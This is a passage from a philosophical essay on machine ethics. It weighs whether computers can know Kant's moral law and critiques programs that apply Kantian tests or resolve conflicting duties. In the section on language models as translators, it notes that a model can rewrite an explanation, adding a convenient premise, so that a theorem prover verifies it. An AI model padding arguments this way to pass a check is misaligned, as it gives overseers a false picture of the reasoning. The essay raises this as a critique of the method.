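Ware then cites Kant's remark that we become aware of pure practical laws "just as we are aware of pure theoretical ...", by attending to their necessity. Ware notes that Grenberg quotes this sentence twice and leaves out the comparison both times. The order of Kant's chapters also supports Ware, because in the *Critique of Practical Reason* Kant first establishes the moral law and only later, in a separate chapter, considers its effect on feeling.

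Grenberg can also cite a passage in which Kant says that "a special kind of feeling" makes known the difference between moral and empirical motives. Ware answers that a feeling could reveal this difference without being the only way to know the law. That seems right. A man may notice from his reluctance to cheat that honesty and profit conflict, although he did not learn from his reluctance that cheating is wrong.

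Two remarks in Kant's discussion of the predispositions count even more heavily against Schönecker. Kant says that our consciousness of the predispositions follows from our consciousness of the moral law, as its effect on the mind. He also says that moral feeling, like pleasure and displeasure in general, is merely subjective and yields no cognition. Schönecker could reply that the respect which reveals the law differs from the feelings in Kant's list of predispositions. But he treats the list as a development of Kant's theory of moral feeling, so he can't easily set these remarks aside.

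In *Immanuel Kant on the Moral Feeling of Respect*, Goy takes a middle position she calls moderate cognitivism. Respect is an effect of the moral law, but it has the same content as a moral judgment and makes that content available to people who can't put it into words. She cites Kant's advice on teaching children with examples from history. In one, a ten-year-old hears about an honest man who refuses to join in slandering an innocent person despite worsening threats. The boy's approval turns into admiration, then amazement, and finally veneration, showing that he understands something about moral worth before he can state a principle.

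This is plausible as an account of how children learn. But another boy might feel the same veneration for a man who kills to avenge an insult, and he could not tell from the feeling that he was wrong. Goy can reply that this is not true respect, since respect comes only from the moral law. The boy would then need something other than the feeling, presumably judgment, to tell true respect from its imitations.

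#### What Mary learns

To support the claim that computers have no feelings, Schönecker uses a thought experiment that the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1982. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows everything the natural sciences can teach about colour. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. She seems to learn something new, namely what it is like to see red. If so, the complete scientific account left something out. Schönecker adds that we can know everything about what a computer is made of and how it works, and that there is nothing it is like to be one.

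Philosophers dispute whether Mary learns a new fact. Some say she only gains an ability, such as imagining red, and Jackson himself later rejected his argument. But even if the argument works, it does not support what Schönecker says about computers. Mary could have studied every cell of a human brain without learning what red looks like. If a complete physical description leaves out the experiences of a being that has them, finding no experience in the description of a computer is no evidence that the computer has none.

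The thought experiment also fits badly with Schönecker's second step. Before she left her room, Mary already knew that ripe tomatoes are red. She had read it, and could have confirmed it with instruments. She lacked only the knowledge of what red looks like. Someone who had mastered moral philosophy but never felt respect would, on first feeling it, learn what it is like to feel bound by a duty. By analogy with Mary, she could have known all along *that* she was bound. Schönecker needs a reason to think that obligation is unlike colour in this respect and more like pain, which a person can't have without feeling it.

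Schönecker sees two difficulties. One is that feelings evolved in creatures made of ordinary matter, so perhaps they could also arise in a computer. He admits that this is possible but thinks it very unlikely, because complexity seems to be a precondition of consciousness and a computer is primitive compared with a single living cell. He sees no more reason to attribute a mind to a computer than to a sewing machine. This is a more honest basis for the fifth step than the Mary example, but it makes the conclusion only probable. The argument also gets weaker as machines get more complex, at least until somebody finds out what kind of complexity matters.

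He adds that a computer with feelings would still not feel respect, because respect comes from reason, which is not a physical thing. But Kant thought we could never understand how a mere thought produces a feeling in human beings. Ware uses this against sceptics who say that a thought can't produce a feeling, since they claim to know something that nobody could know. The same objection seems to apply to anyone who says that reason could never produce a feeling in a machine.

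The other difficulty is the holy will. A holy being has no inclinations to overcome, so it feels no respect, yet Kant regards its will as perfectly good. So practical reason as such can't require respect. A computer has no inclinations either, and might seem closer to a holy being than to us. Schönecker answers that holy beings have a will and computers do not, because willing is always directed at something and a computer's internal states are not about anything. But then the lack of a will is enough to exclude computers, and the argument from feeling is no longer needed. He concedes that it is hard to say how a holy being wills the good without moral feelings.

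### What this means for a program that only gives verdicts

Schönecker's argument gives no reason to think a program would fail if its only task were to report correctly whether an act is permitted. He holds that reason supplies the content of duty, and he accepts that a computer could act in accordance with duty. But he denies that it could act *from* duty or understand what it was doing.

If Ware and *Why Kant Is Not a Moral Intuitionist* are right, a machine's lack of feeling would not by itself prevent it from knowing that the moral law binds. This does not show that any machine has such knowledge. Ware describes a conscious awareness of necessity, and a program can print "This is binding on everyone" without being aware of anything. That lack of awareness makes no difference to the accuracy of the program's verdicts.

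Respect matters more when a system has to act on its verdicts. A person who judges that she ought to tell the truth may still lie, which is why Kant needed a moral motive. A programmer can make a program follow its verdicts without one, for instance by blocking every action it has classified as forbidden. Kant would not call this respect, and the program would deserve no moral credit for its honesty, but it would not make any promise it had classified as false.

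Goy's reading raises a more practical worry. If feeling helps people see what matters in a situation before they can explain it, a program without feelings needs another way to detect it, or it will miss things that a decent ten-year-old would notice. Unlike a lack of respect, this failing would affect the program's verdicts, so a programmer could test for it.

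## Programs that apply Kantian tests

Moshe Kroy put parts of Kant's universal-law and humanity formulas into formal logic in 1976. Four later proposals for machines to apply such tests, published between 2006 and 2022, have shaped the field. They differ in which formula they use and how much they leave to the computer. In all four, someone must first describe the situation in the program's terms, and that description often determines the verdict.

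### Powers on three ways to test a maxim

In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006), Thomas Powers aims only for a "simulacrum of ethical deliberation", and adds that a great many humans may do no better. The machine would take in a maxim and return a verdict on the act. Powers considers three accounts of how it might reach that verdict, each suited to a different kind of logic.

On the simplest account, the test checks only for consistency. The program rewrites the maxim as a rule for everyone, adds the known facts, and forbids the act if it derives a contradiction. But "everyone short of money makes a false promise" leads to a contradiction only after someone adds that lenders stop believing promises that everyone breaks, and that a promise nobody believes brings in no money. *Deontological Machine Ethics* warned in 2005 that without such additions, the test may catch only maxims that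 are obviously contradictory, such as "I will keep all my promises and break this one." The paper suggests "buttressing" the test with further rules, but the verdict then depends on which rules the programmer thinks of.

A more realistic account treats the test as commonsense practical reasoning. People assume that lenders usually believe a promise to repay, but drop the assumption when they hear that a particular lender has been cheated twice. *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* connects this with nonmonotonic logic, in which new information can cancel a conclusion. Such logic fits the practice of promising better than strict deduction does, since the practice survives a fair number of broken promises. However, someone has to write down what is usually true and what counts as an exception. The program may also search forever. It may rely on "lenders usually believe promises" only if it can't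 derive an exception, and once the rules contain words like "all" and "some", no program can always establish that something isn't derivable.

The remaining account is coherence, in which the machine checks whether a new maxim fits with those it already accepts. If they clash, the machine rejects the new maxim or gives up an older one. This would suit a machine that learns over time, but the result can be no better than the maxims it starts with. A machine that began with a swindler's maxims might reject honesty because it didn't fit. So a person has to choose the first maxims and decide which of them the machine should give up first.

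Powers didn't test any of these on a computer. The two researchers who built the first system described below pointed out that the paper contains neither a detailed formalization nor a program.

### Lindner and Bentzen's causal models

In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018), Lindner and Bentzen chose the humanity formula because it concerns means and ends, which a causal model can represent. They want a rule precise enough for a robot to apply, and they say they are not trying to interpret Kant accurately.

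The user gives the program a small model of the situation, which contains:

- the actions available, the background facts and the possible consequences, each of which is either true or false
- equations that say what leads to what, for example that the light comes on if someone presses the switch and the bulb isn't broken
- the goals of each action
- a list of the people who matter, with a plus or a minus for each action or consequence that affects one of them

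The program works out causes by asking what would have happened otherwise. One event causes another if both occur and the later one would not have occurred without the earlier one. (This goes wrong in some cases, as Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge. If a man has taken a fatal dose of poison and someone then shoots him, the shot doesn't count as a cause of his death, because he would have died anyway.)

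The program uses these causes to apply three definitions. An action treats a person as an *end* if at least one of its goals affects her positively and none affects her negatively. The other two definitions are alternative readings of treating someone as a *means*. On Reading 1, an action treats her as a means if the action, or something it brings about, both affects her and helps to cause a goal. On Reading 2, it does so if the action or one of its direct consequences affects her, whether or not that helps to achieve anything. The program permits an action only if everyone the action treats as a means is also treated as an end.

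Kant's false promise shows how this works. Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice and intends never to pay it back. The model has one action, borrowing, and one consequence, that Bob keeps the money forever, which is also his goal. Both the borrowing and the keeping have a plus for Bob and a minus for Alice. The program then reasons as follows:

1. The borrowing affects Alice.
2. The borrowing causes Bob's goal, because he couldn't keep the money if he hadn't borrowed it.
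3. So the action treats Alice as a means, on either reading.
4. Bob's only goal affects Alice negatively, so the action doesn't treat her as an end.
5. The action is therefore impermissible.

The verdict is right, but the model contains no promise or lie. If Bob had robbed Alice at gunpoint, the model could have been the same except for the name of the action. The verdict depends on the minus beside Alice's name. Suppose Alice gives Bob 100 dollars for his birthday, and he means to keep that forever too. The program will permit him to accept it only if the user enters a plus for Alice, on the grounds that she wants him to have the money. The user therefore has to decide whether the transfer is a gift or a swindle before choosing the sign.

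The goals raise the same problem. In the model of suicide, Bob wants to kill himself to escape severe pain. Lindner and Bentzen make his death the goal and record that it affects nobody, because a person who no longer exists can't benefit from anything. The action therefore treats Bob as a means and not as an end, and the program classifies it as forbidden. It classifies amputating his leg to save his life as permitted, because survival is good for him. But Bob's purpose, as they describe it, was relief from pain. If a user entered relief as the goal and recorded it as good for Bob, the program would classify the suicide as permitted. Philosophers can argue about whether the end of pain benefits someone who dies in the process, but the program uses whichever answer the user enters.

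The definitions are also demanding. In one case, Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see Alice pleased. Everyone gains, but the program forbids the gift because Alice's happiness isn't among Bob's goals. If the user adds it to his goals, the program permits the gift. Lindner and Bentzen accept that, by the same rule, a taxi passenger must have the driver's earnings among her goals, and a man defending himself against a murderer must aim to keep the murderer out of jail. On the usual reading of Kant, it is enough for the passenger to pay the fare the driver agreed to. The program cannot represent consent, so it would forbid her ride if his earnings weren't among her goals.

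In the trolley case, Reading 1 permits the bystander to pull the lever and Reading 2 forbids it, according to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Bentzen and Lindner 2017). Kleingeld would accept the first verdict and Schmidt the second. Bentzen and Lindner leave the choice of reading to whoever builds the model.

Neither reading yields a duty to help. If Bob walks past while Alice drowns, he doesn't use her as a means, so the program permits him to walk past. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a "meritorious principle", which requires the agent to choose, among the permitted actions, one whose goals benefit the most people, so Bob must rescue Alice. But Kant's wide duty leaves people some choice about when and whom to help, while the added principle leaves a choice only when two actions benefit the same number of people. It also ranks actions by how many people they benefit,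 which Schmidt and Timmermann think a Kantian should not do.

Lindner and Bentzen work through seven small models, which cover three of the four examples Kant gives in the *Groundwork*. They report that their program fails on the remaining example, a talented man who prefers to enjoy himself. Art and idleness both benefit him, so the program can't distinguish between them.

Unlike Powers, they wrote software. The test is part of HERA, a free library for the programming language Python, and the paper includes a session on the suicide case. The program returns "True" for whether Bob is a means, "False" for whether he is an end, and "False" as its verdict on the action.

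### Kim, Hooker and Donaldson's test propositions

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, wanted to keep moral principles separate from observations of how people behave, because a machine that learns ethics by imitation will learn people's faults too. Their example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had to shut down because it picked up racist and misogynistic language from Twitter users. In their proposal, moral philosophy supplies a principle, logic turns the principle into a "test proposition" about a particular plan, and observation, perhaps with the help of machine learning, establishes whether the proposition is true.

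What goes in is an action plan, which consists of an act and the reasons the agent takes to justify it. A man who steals a watch from an open display might have the plan "If I want something in a shop and can get away with stealing it, I will steal it." Write C(a) for his reasons and A(a) for his act. The generalization principle, which is their version of the universal-law test, requires this to be true:

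◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

The arrow means that a person takes the reasons to justify the act, P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "agent a can rationally believe that". In words, the thief must be able to rationally believe that everyone could have his plan while his reasons still applied to him and he still stole the watch. Kim and colleagues argue that he can't believe this, because if everyone stole, shops would tighten security and he could no longer get away with it. They suggest checking this prediction by asking shop owners how they would react.

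The same principle gives a sensible answer about ambulance sirens. If a driver, or the designer of a driverless ambulance, plans to use the siren whenever it would save time, the test proposition is that sirens would still save time if every ambulance used them on every trip. If other motorists would start to ignore them, the proposition is false and the plan is unethical.

The logic contributes less than the notation suggests. Kim and colleagues say they define no deductive system or formal semantics and use symbols only to state their principles more exactly. The symbols do make it easier to see that "possible" changes its meaning from case to case. In one case, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows close behind. The driver may brake because it is possible that the second car will stop in time, "even if this is improbable". But it is also possible, though improbable,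 that shops would keep leaving watches on open display if everybody stole them. If a bare possibility excuses the driver, it should also excuse the thief. Someone has to decide how likely an outcome must be before it counts as possible, because the formula does not specify this.

Another of their principles, respect for autonomy, covers the pedestrian case. It forbids an agent to adopt a plan that she must believe is inconsistent with somebody else's ethical plan, unless that person has given informed consent. Two plans are consistent if both acts can happen together, or if the reasons for the acts can never apply at the same time.

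Suppose a woman starts to cross the road to catch a bus and a passer-by pulls her out of the path of a car she hasn't noticed. He obviously hasn't wronged her. In the paper's encoding, her plan is to cross if no car is coming, and his is to stop her if a car is coming. These reasons can't both apply, so the plans are consistent and he respects her autonomy. But she stepped out because she saw no car. If her plan is instead encoded as crossing whenever she sees no car coming, both sets of reasons can apply at once, even though she can't cross if he stops her. Under the principle, saving her life then violates her autonomy. Both are reasonable ways to encode her plan.

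McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, gives a simpler counterexample. Two guests at a party each plan to take the last slice of brie. The guest who gets there first frustrates the other's plan, but he hasn't done anything wrong. Kim and colleagues could answer that each guest plans to take the slice *if it is still there*, so the plans don't conflict. That seems right, but for the principle to work, someone has again had to describe the plans so that intuitively innocent ones don't conflict.

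McDonald also objects that the tests are too demanding for a machine, which would need to judge what it is rational to believe and imagine a world in which everybody steals. This was a serious obstacle in 2022, but language models can now describe in detail how shops would respond to widespread theft, so the objection is much weaker as a point about prediction. It still applies to deciding what counts as possible, because predictions don't set that threshold.

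McDonald would give more weight to the humanity formula, and thinks a machine would need moral insight to recognise what makes someone a person and when someone is treating a person merely as a means. Lindner and Bentzen's program avoids having to recognise persons only because the user types in their names.

The third principle in *Taking Principles Seriously* is a form of utilitarianism. Among the plans that pass the other two tests, the agent must choose one that produces at least as much total benefit as any other. For example, a car should wait for a gap in the traffic in places where drivers expect it to, because pulling out would risk a crash. McDonald complains that the paper never defines utility or explains how a machine would measure it.

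Kim and colleagues discuss five cases. They work out each test proposition on paper and judge for themselves whether it is true, without collecting the observations their method calls for. They think a program could generate the propositions for the generalization and autonomy tests fairly easily, but that the utilitarian proposition would be harder to generate.

### Singh's theorem prover

Lavanya Singh went further in *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) by checking the proofs with Isabelle, a program that verifies each step of a proof and can also search for proofs itself. The underlying logic is a dyadic deontic logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, in which an obligation always belongs to a context, as in "given that you have broken the vase, you ought to pay for it". Other researchers had already put this logic into Isabelle, and Singh added about a hundred lines.

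The input is a maxim with three parts: circumstances, act and goal. The new lines define what it takes for a maxim to pass:

- A person *wills* a maxim if, in every possible world where the circumstances hold, she does the act.
- A maxim is *effective* for her if the goal comes about when she wills it and doesn't come about when she doesn't.
- A maxim is *not universalizable* if it would be ineffective when everyone willed it.
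- Any well-formed maxim that is not universalizable is prohibited.

The last line is the universal-law formula on Korsgaard's practical reading, and Singh adds it to the logic as an axiom. Nitpick, a companion tool that searches for counterexamples, confirmed that the axiom is consistent with the logic and doesn't already follow from it.

To prove in Isabelle that lying is wrong, Singh defines a lie as a maxim of knowingly saying something false for a goal that requires somebody to believe it. Singh also assumes that if everyone utters a particular falsehood, nobody believes it. If everyone willed the maxim, everyone would utter the falsehood, nobody would believe it, and the liar couldn't reach her goal, so the maxim is prohibited.

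The program classifies jokes as permissible. Kant's critics have asked whether his ban on lying would forbid them, and Korsgaard answered that a joke doesn't need to deceive anyone. Singh accordingly defines a joke as a falsehood told for a goal that doesn't require belief. The program can distinguish lies from jokes only as well as its definitions do, and this one covers more than jokes. If a man calls his colleague a thief at a party just to humiliate her, and everybody there knows it is false, he is also telling a falsehood for a goal that doesn't require belief, so the program would permit it too.

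Singh's other example follows Korsgaard's version of the murderer at the door, in which the murderer hides what he is up to. The proof lists six assumptions, three of them about who would believe whom. Isabelle's proof that the lie is permissible uses only two of the six: that the *murderer's* maxim is well formed and that there is a murderer at the door. According to a comment in the code, the common-sense assumptions went unused because they were too weak to produce a prohibition. The proof therefore reaches Korsgaard's verdict without her argument that the lie would still deceive the murderer.

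Singh added the requirement that maxims be well formed after finding that the axiom led to contradictions when applied to maxims like "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast", whose circumstances already contain the act and the goal. Excluding such maxims removed the contradictions, and Singh presents this as a small philosophical discovery made with the help of software.

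However, the printed definition of a well-formed maxim is wrong. It requires the statement "if the circumstances hold, she does the act" to be false in *every* possible world. In this logic, an if-statement is false only where its first half is true and its second half is false, so a maxim is well formed only if the agent doesn't act on it in any possible world. Nobody could then will it in Singh's sense, which makes "if everyone wills it, it is ineffective" automatically true, because its first half is false. Taken literally, the axiom would prohibit every well-formed maxim, even one about harmless jokes. Singh presumably meant that the circumstances shouldn't guarantee the act in all worlds, which is easy to write instead. Isabelle can't catch this kind of error because it checks whether conclusions follow from the definitions, not whether the definitions match what their author meant.

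Singh also ran eight tests of whether the system behaves as a Kantian theory should. They check, for instance, that an obligation for one person is an obligation for everyone, that obligations never contradict each other, and that the system can prohibit both acts that depend on a convention, such as promising, and natural acts, such as killing. The logic without any Kantian axiom passed none of the eight, Kroy's 1976 formalization passed two, and Singh's passed all of them. The comparison shows real progress over Kroy's system, which roughly makes whatever is permissible for one person permissible for everyone and doesn't represent maxims at all. But Singh wrote the tests and checked the system against them while building it, so its perfect score is weaker evidence than a good score on somebody else's tests would be.

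Testing natural acts takes some ingenuity. Korsgaard gives the example of a mother who kills her crying babies to get some sleep. Singh argues that the mother must be alive to sleep, and that if all mothers did this, her own mother could have killed her as a baby. The maxim then undermines itself, provided that it was already a universal law when she was a baby. It isn't clear whether the argument applies to a mother who was a quiet baby.

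Singh acknowledges that the hardest part lies outside the program. Anyone using it in practice would need an "input parser" that turns a real situation into a maxim. Singh imagines a military drone that could bomb a weapons factory beside a hospital. Turning this option into a maxim would require deciding whether to include the hospital and the hope of a quicker end to the war.

A footnote gives an example of what can go wrong at this stage. Some critics say that Kant's test forbids a man to marry a man, because if all men did so there would be no more children. Kantians reply that this misstates the man's maxim, which is to marry the person he loves. Both descriptions can fit the same marriage, but they lead to opposite verdicts. Choosing the right one requires some understanding of why people marry.

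### Olson's logic and its background facts

Olson's *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) is the most direct successor to this work. Like Singh, Olson adopts the practical reading, but Olson's logic represents causes explicitly. To act on a maxim, an agent must take her act to be a cause of her goal. Olson also replaces the informal step of imagining that everyone acts on the maxim with a mechanical one. The program would take "Karli will make a false promise to Jan in order to have money to travel", replace the names with variables, and produce "Everyone who wants money to travel makes a false promise to someone."

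Olson's maxims do not include circumstances, so people cannot add irrelevant details to a maxim until it passes, but some ordinary distinctions become harder to state. For example, an ambulance driver who uses the siren only in emergencies would have to make the emergency part of her purpose.

Olson proves three verdicts by hand: that false promising, murdering a rival for a job and never helping anyone are all impermissible. The proof about promising needs three background facts:

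1. Someone besides Karli wants money to travel.
2. A promise to repay gets a person money only if the lender believes it.
3. Lenders believe promises to repay only if nobody in their world makes a false one.

If everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise, then by the first fact somebody makes one. By the third, no lender believes any promise, so by the second, Karli's promise won't get her the money. But acting on her maxim commits her to thinking that it will get her the money, so she contradicts herself.

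The third fact isn't true, since people make false promises every day and lenders go on lending. It also makes the logic far too strict. Suppose somebody adds the true statement that a stranger falsely promised last year to repay a loan. The third fact then implies that no lender believes any promise, and the second implies that no promise gets anybody money. Karli's *honest* promise to repay Jan leads to the same contradiction, so the logic forbids that too. Olson recognises the source of the problem, citing Powers's observation that promising survives occasional defeats, and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most". Someone would then have to specify how many broken promises it takes before lenders stop believing promises.

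The proof about helping has a different oddity. Olson assumes that everyone wants leisure and that nobody can stay alive without some help from others. In a world where people never help, Karli would be dead, but she has to be alive to will anything, so the maxim of never helping in order to have leisure fails. The proof neatly derives a wide duty, since it requires her to help somebody at some time without specifying whom or when. But Olson defines an obligation as the impermissibility of the opposite behaviour *for the same purpose*, so the result is that Karli is obligated to help someone in order to have time for leisure. Olson wants machines that do the right thing for the right reasons, and this is not Kant's reason for helping people.

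The logic classifies a maxim as impermissible unless it can prove that the maxim is permissible. This prevents an act from being permitted merely because facts are missing, but missing facts could then cause an innocent act to be forbidden.

Olson concedes that choosing the inputs may still require moral judgment. A user could truthfully describe Karli's murder of Jan as destroying a collection of cells, and the logic might then permit the killing.

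### Language models as translators

Singh's program lacks a parser to translate English input into logic, a job that language models have become good enough to attempt since 2022. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) had two models turn moral arguments into formulas for Isabelle to check. They compared four logics, including the one Singh used, on 103 examples, 47 of them about bioethics. None of the logics contains a Kantian test, so the study is relevant here only to translation.

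In one example, a patient who is severely confused by a high fever refuses a simple treatment that would save his life. The premises are that people should respect others' autonomy and that promoting their wellbeing is good. According to the explanation, he isn't competent to refuse, so his refusal gives no reason against treating him, and the doctor ought to treat him. The language model translates the premises and explanation for Isabelle, which searches for a proof. If Isabelle doesn't find one, the model receives the failed step, rewrites the explanation and tries again, up to three times.

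The best combination, GPT-4o with a simple logic in which whatever is obligatory is also permitted, produced an explanation that Isabelle could verify in 80 of 103 cases (77.67 per cent). Both language models are old by now, and current ones would very likely do better. But success here means that the conclusion follows from the explanation, which the model may have rewritten to make it follow. If the missing step is "a confused patient's refusal doesn't count", the model can add it, and Isabelle will verify the argument just as it would with a more careful premise about how confused the patient has to be. Farjami and colleagues show that a machine can now do much of the formal work of translating a moral argument, but their success rate doesn't measure whether the machine has put the right premises into it.

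The prompt in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) shows especially clearly how the encoding can affect the result. In this experiment, a language model reads a text, picks out the moral dilemmas, and writes the two competing duties as constraints for Z3, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together. The prompt includes an instruction that the duties "SHOULD be mutually exclusive when possible", and a suggestion to write one as a statement and the other as its negation. If Z3 then finds that the duties can't both be satisfied, that result may only reflect the prompt's instructions. For example, a doctor might be able to respect a patient's wishes and protect his health by waiting an hour for the fever to come down, but encoding the duties as "treat" and "do not treat" rules that out.

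## How programs can handle conflicting duties

Even a careful programmer can write two duties that conflict. Suppose a delivery robot must bring medicine to customers by the promised time and must never cross a pavement that the police have closed. It can obey both rules until the police close the only pavement to a customer who is waiting for insulin. Wright (2022), in *Rightful Machines*, gives a similar example from traffic law. One ordinance requires drivers to stop at stop signs, another forbids them to stop in front of military bases, and an agency later puts up a stop sign in front of a base.

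### From two duties to every duty

Here c means "the robot crosses the closed pavement". The robot can deliver on time only by crossing, so the delivery rule makes crossing obligatory, O(c), while the police rule makes not crossing obligatory, O(not-c).

Standard deontic logic includes the no-conflict thesis as an axiom, deontic consistency, which says that O(c) implies that O(not-c) is false. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, an earlier version of Wright's argument, treats this as a formal counterpart of Kant's claim that duties cannot collide. A program that uses the axiom and also accepts both of the robot's rules contradicts itself. In classical logic, it can then prove any statement, true or false.

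The obvious remedy is to drop the axiom, but that leads to the following derivation, which Wright (2018), in *Rightful Machines*, a thesis with the same title, gives in general form:

1. O(c) (from the delivery rule)
2. O(not-c) (from the police rule)
3. O(c and not-c) (from 1 and 2, by agglomeration)
4. O(q) (from 3, by inheritance, because "c and not-c" implies every statement q)

Since q can be any statement, it can be "the robot drives into the canal" or "the robot stays out of the canal". The robot therefore has a duty to do each, and by the same reasoning everything else is both obligatory and forbidden.

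Kant would say that line 1 or line 2 must be false, because one of the two rules supplies only a ground of obligation in this case. Even if he is right, the programmer doesn't know which line to delete.

Logicians have tried to stop the derivation by weakening the rules it uses. Some give up the principle that a contradiction implies everything, but they tend to lose ordinary inferences too. For example, if Smith ought to fight in the war or do alternative service, and ought not to fight, then he ought to do alternative service, but most of these logics can't derive that. Others restrict agglomeration or inheritance, so that the robot no longer has a duty to drive into the canal. But it still has a duty to cross and a duty not to, and the logic doesn't help it choose. Wright objects that these logics isolate contradictions that ought to be resolved.

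### Ranking, exceptions, defaults and referral

A programmer could rank the duties in advance. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a system for running language-model agents in which each norm belongs to a level in a fixed hierarchy. Ethical norms have a priority of 6000, legal norms 5000 and economic norms 1500. The robot waits at the tape if the programmer classifies the delivery as economic, but crosses if she classifies it as ethical because a diabetic needs the insulin. The hierarchy also puts prudence (4500) above physical safety (3500), so a prudential norm would outrank a norm against injuring pedestrians.

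A ranking like this comes from outside Kant, and *Springdrift* bases its system on a modern version of Stoicism. Kant's rule is that the stronger ground wins in a particular case, which doesn't imply that every ground of one kind beats every ground of another. His lectures do rank perfect duties above imperfect ones in that way, but a program that followed them would put repaying the rich lender's penny before helping the poor.

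A programmer could write exceptions into the rules, as in "Deliver on time unless the police have closed the way." This fits Kant's conclusion, because rules that included all their exceptions would no longer conflict. Donagan understood moral rules in much this way. The approach is harder to reconcile with Kant's objection to exceptions in his essay on lying. In practice, somebody also has to think of the exceptions beforehand, such as a police officer waving the robot through or tape left over from yesterday.

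Defeasible reasoning comes closest to what Kant says about grounds, especially on Timmermann's reading. The robot treats each rule as a reason for a conclusion and withdraws the conclusion if something defeats it. The defeated rule stays in the program but creates no duty in that case. The programmer still has to specify which rule defeats which, and since Kant gives no measure of strength, this information also has to come from outside his theory.

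Programmers have tried several ways to decide which duty should prevail when two conflict. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) describes one system that follows whichever norm best serves the agent's own goals and another that learns what society prefers. Kant would reject choosing by the agent's goals, since duties are supposed to bind the agent whatever its goals are. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes replacing yes-or-no verdicts with degrees of compliance. Degrees make sense for punctuality, since arriving five minutes late is better than arriving an hour late, but they don't settle which rule matters more.

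Finally, the robot could stop and call a dispatcher. This requires no ranking in the program, and it fits Kant's view that applying rules takes judgment. But the dispatcher then has to work out which ground is stronger, with no more help from Kant than the programmer had. The robot also fails to deliver the insulin while it waits, so the instruction to wait needs its own justification.

### Default rules and answer sets

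Answer set programming is an efficient way to carry out defeasible reasoning on a computer. Wright introduces it with an example about birds. Suppose a program contains the strict rules that birds fly, that penguins are birds and that penguins don't fly, along with the facts that Tweety is a bird and Chilly is a penguin. The rules lead to a contradiction about Chilly, so the program returns no answer, even about Tweety. The solution is to make "birds fly" a default, so that the program concludes a bird flies unless it can show that the bird doesn't. The program then concludes that Tweety flies and Chilly does not. If someone adds that Tweety is also a penguin, it withdraws its conclusion that she flies.

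The robot's duties can become defaults in the same way:

1. The robot ought to cross if a delivery is due and the program cannot show that it ought not to cross.
2. The robot ought not to cross if the police have closed the pavement and the program cannot show that it ought to cross.

An answer set is, roughly, a set of conclusions that supports itself. To test a candidate set, the program deletes every rule that the set blocks, treats the remaining "cannot show" conditions as satisfied, and checks whether the rules that are left yield exactly that set.

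The candidate "it ought to cross" passes because it blocks rule 2, and rule 1 then yields "it ought to cross". "It ought not to cross" passes in the same way, with the rules swapped. A candidate containing neither conclusion fails because both rules apply and yield both conclusions. A candidate containing both fails because it blocks both rules, so nothing follows.

The program therefore returns two answer sets, one for each way of resolving the conflict. It no longer derives a duty to drive into the canal, but it doesn't determine what the robot should do.

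Some systems resolve conflicts between rules automatically by preferring the more specific rule. This works when "penguins don't fly" overrides "birds fly", but Wright thinks it is dangerous in law. Suppose that killers should be punished, that all soldiers are killers, and that soldiers should not be punished. The rule about soldiers is more specific, so the system would also excuse a soldier who had committed war crimes.

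### Why Wright turns to public law

Wright wants public law, rather than programmers, to choose between the answer sets. She starts from Kant's distinction between duties of right, which others may enforce, and duties of virtue, which nobody may enforce. Duties of right concern only outward conduct, so a builder who finishes a house on time has fulfilled the contract whether she acted from a sense of honour or fear of a lawsuit.

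Legal duties are well suited to machines because a machine doesn't need a moral motive to comply with them. Schönecker's argument that computers cannot feel respect is therefore no obstacle. Legal duties are also more precise. A Minnesota statute about helping at the scene of an accident is much easier to apply than a general duty to help others.

Wright also argues that programmers have no authority to settle disputes about people's rights. On her reading, Kant holds that reason alone cannot determine what people owe each other in particular cases, and that nobody may impose their own answer on an equal, so only a legitimate public authority can settle these disputes. If she is right, the reason-alone thesis is wrong about verdicts even for the duties Kant defines most strictly, because reaching those verdicts requires legislatures and courts as well as reasoning.

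Popular opinion is no substitute for such an authority. In the Moral Machine experiment, researchers asked millions of people online whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit, and many preferred to spare people of higher social status. Wright thinks a car that acted on this preference would fail to treat people as equals.

Wright understands the no-conflict thesis differently from most interpreters. Legal duties do conflict, as the stop sign in front of the military base shows. She therefore treats consistency as something justice requires of the law rather than a fact about it. Nobody could consent to the enforcement of two contradictory duties, because the police could then punish drivers whatever they did, so a court or legislature has to change one of the rules. Her reading is strained, since Kant calls collisions of duty inconceivable in the paragraph she is interpreting,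 and Timmermann's reading fits the text better. But Wright's is more useful to programmers because it gives them a reason to report the contradiction to somebody with the authority to remove it.

Wright's priority of right over virtue also differs from the priority of narrow over wide duties. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* allows a wide duty to save a drowning child to override a strict ethical duty to keep a lunch date. Someone who follows Wright can therefore stop for an injured cyclist on the way to look at a friend's car, as long as the promise to the friend was not a legal contract.

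### A killing in self-defence

Wright works through an example in which someone is attacked, retreats, and then shoots the attacker dead. The program contains two default rules:

- It is permissible to kill in self-defence, unless this rule gives way.
- It is obligatory not to kill when the killing is murder, unless this rule gives way.

Self-defence and murder have separate legal definitions. Self-defence requires that the person was attacked, retreated and used force. Murder requires killing a person with malice. The shooting satisfies both definitions.

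At first the program returns three answer sets. In one, both rules give way and there is no ruling, so Wright adds a condition that excludes it. In each of the other two, only one rule gives way. The shooting is permissible if that is the murder rule and forbidden if it is the self-defence rule.

The program does not resolve the conflict itself, so Wright takes the resolution from the common law, where self-defence justifies a killing that would otherwise be murder. Wright adds self-defence to the murder rule as a strict exception, and the program then returns a single answer set, in which the shooting is permissible.

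Other rules can still override the murder rule. Wright next supposes that the shooter did not retreat but was too terrified to understand what he was doing. Self-defence no longer applies, but a new rule excusing the insane conflicts with the murder rule. The program again returns two answer sets until someone with authority decides between them.

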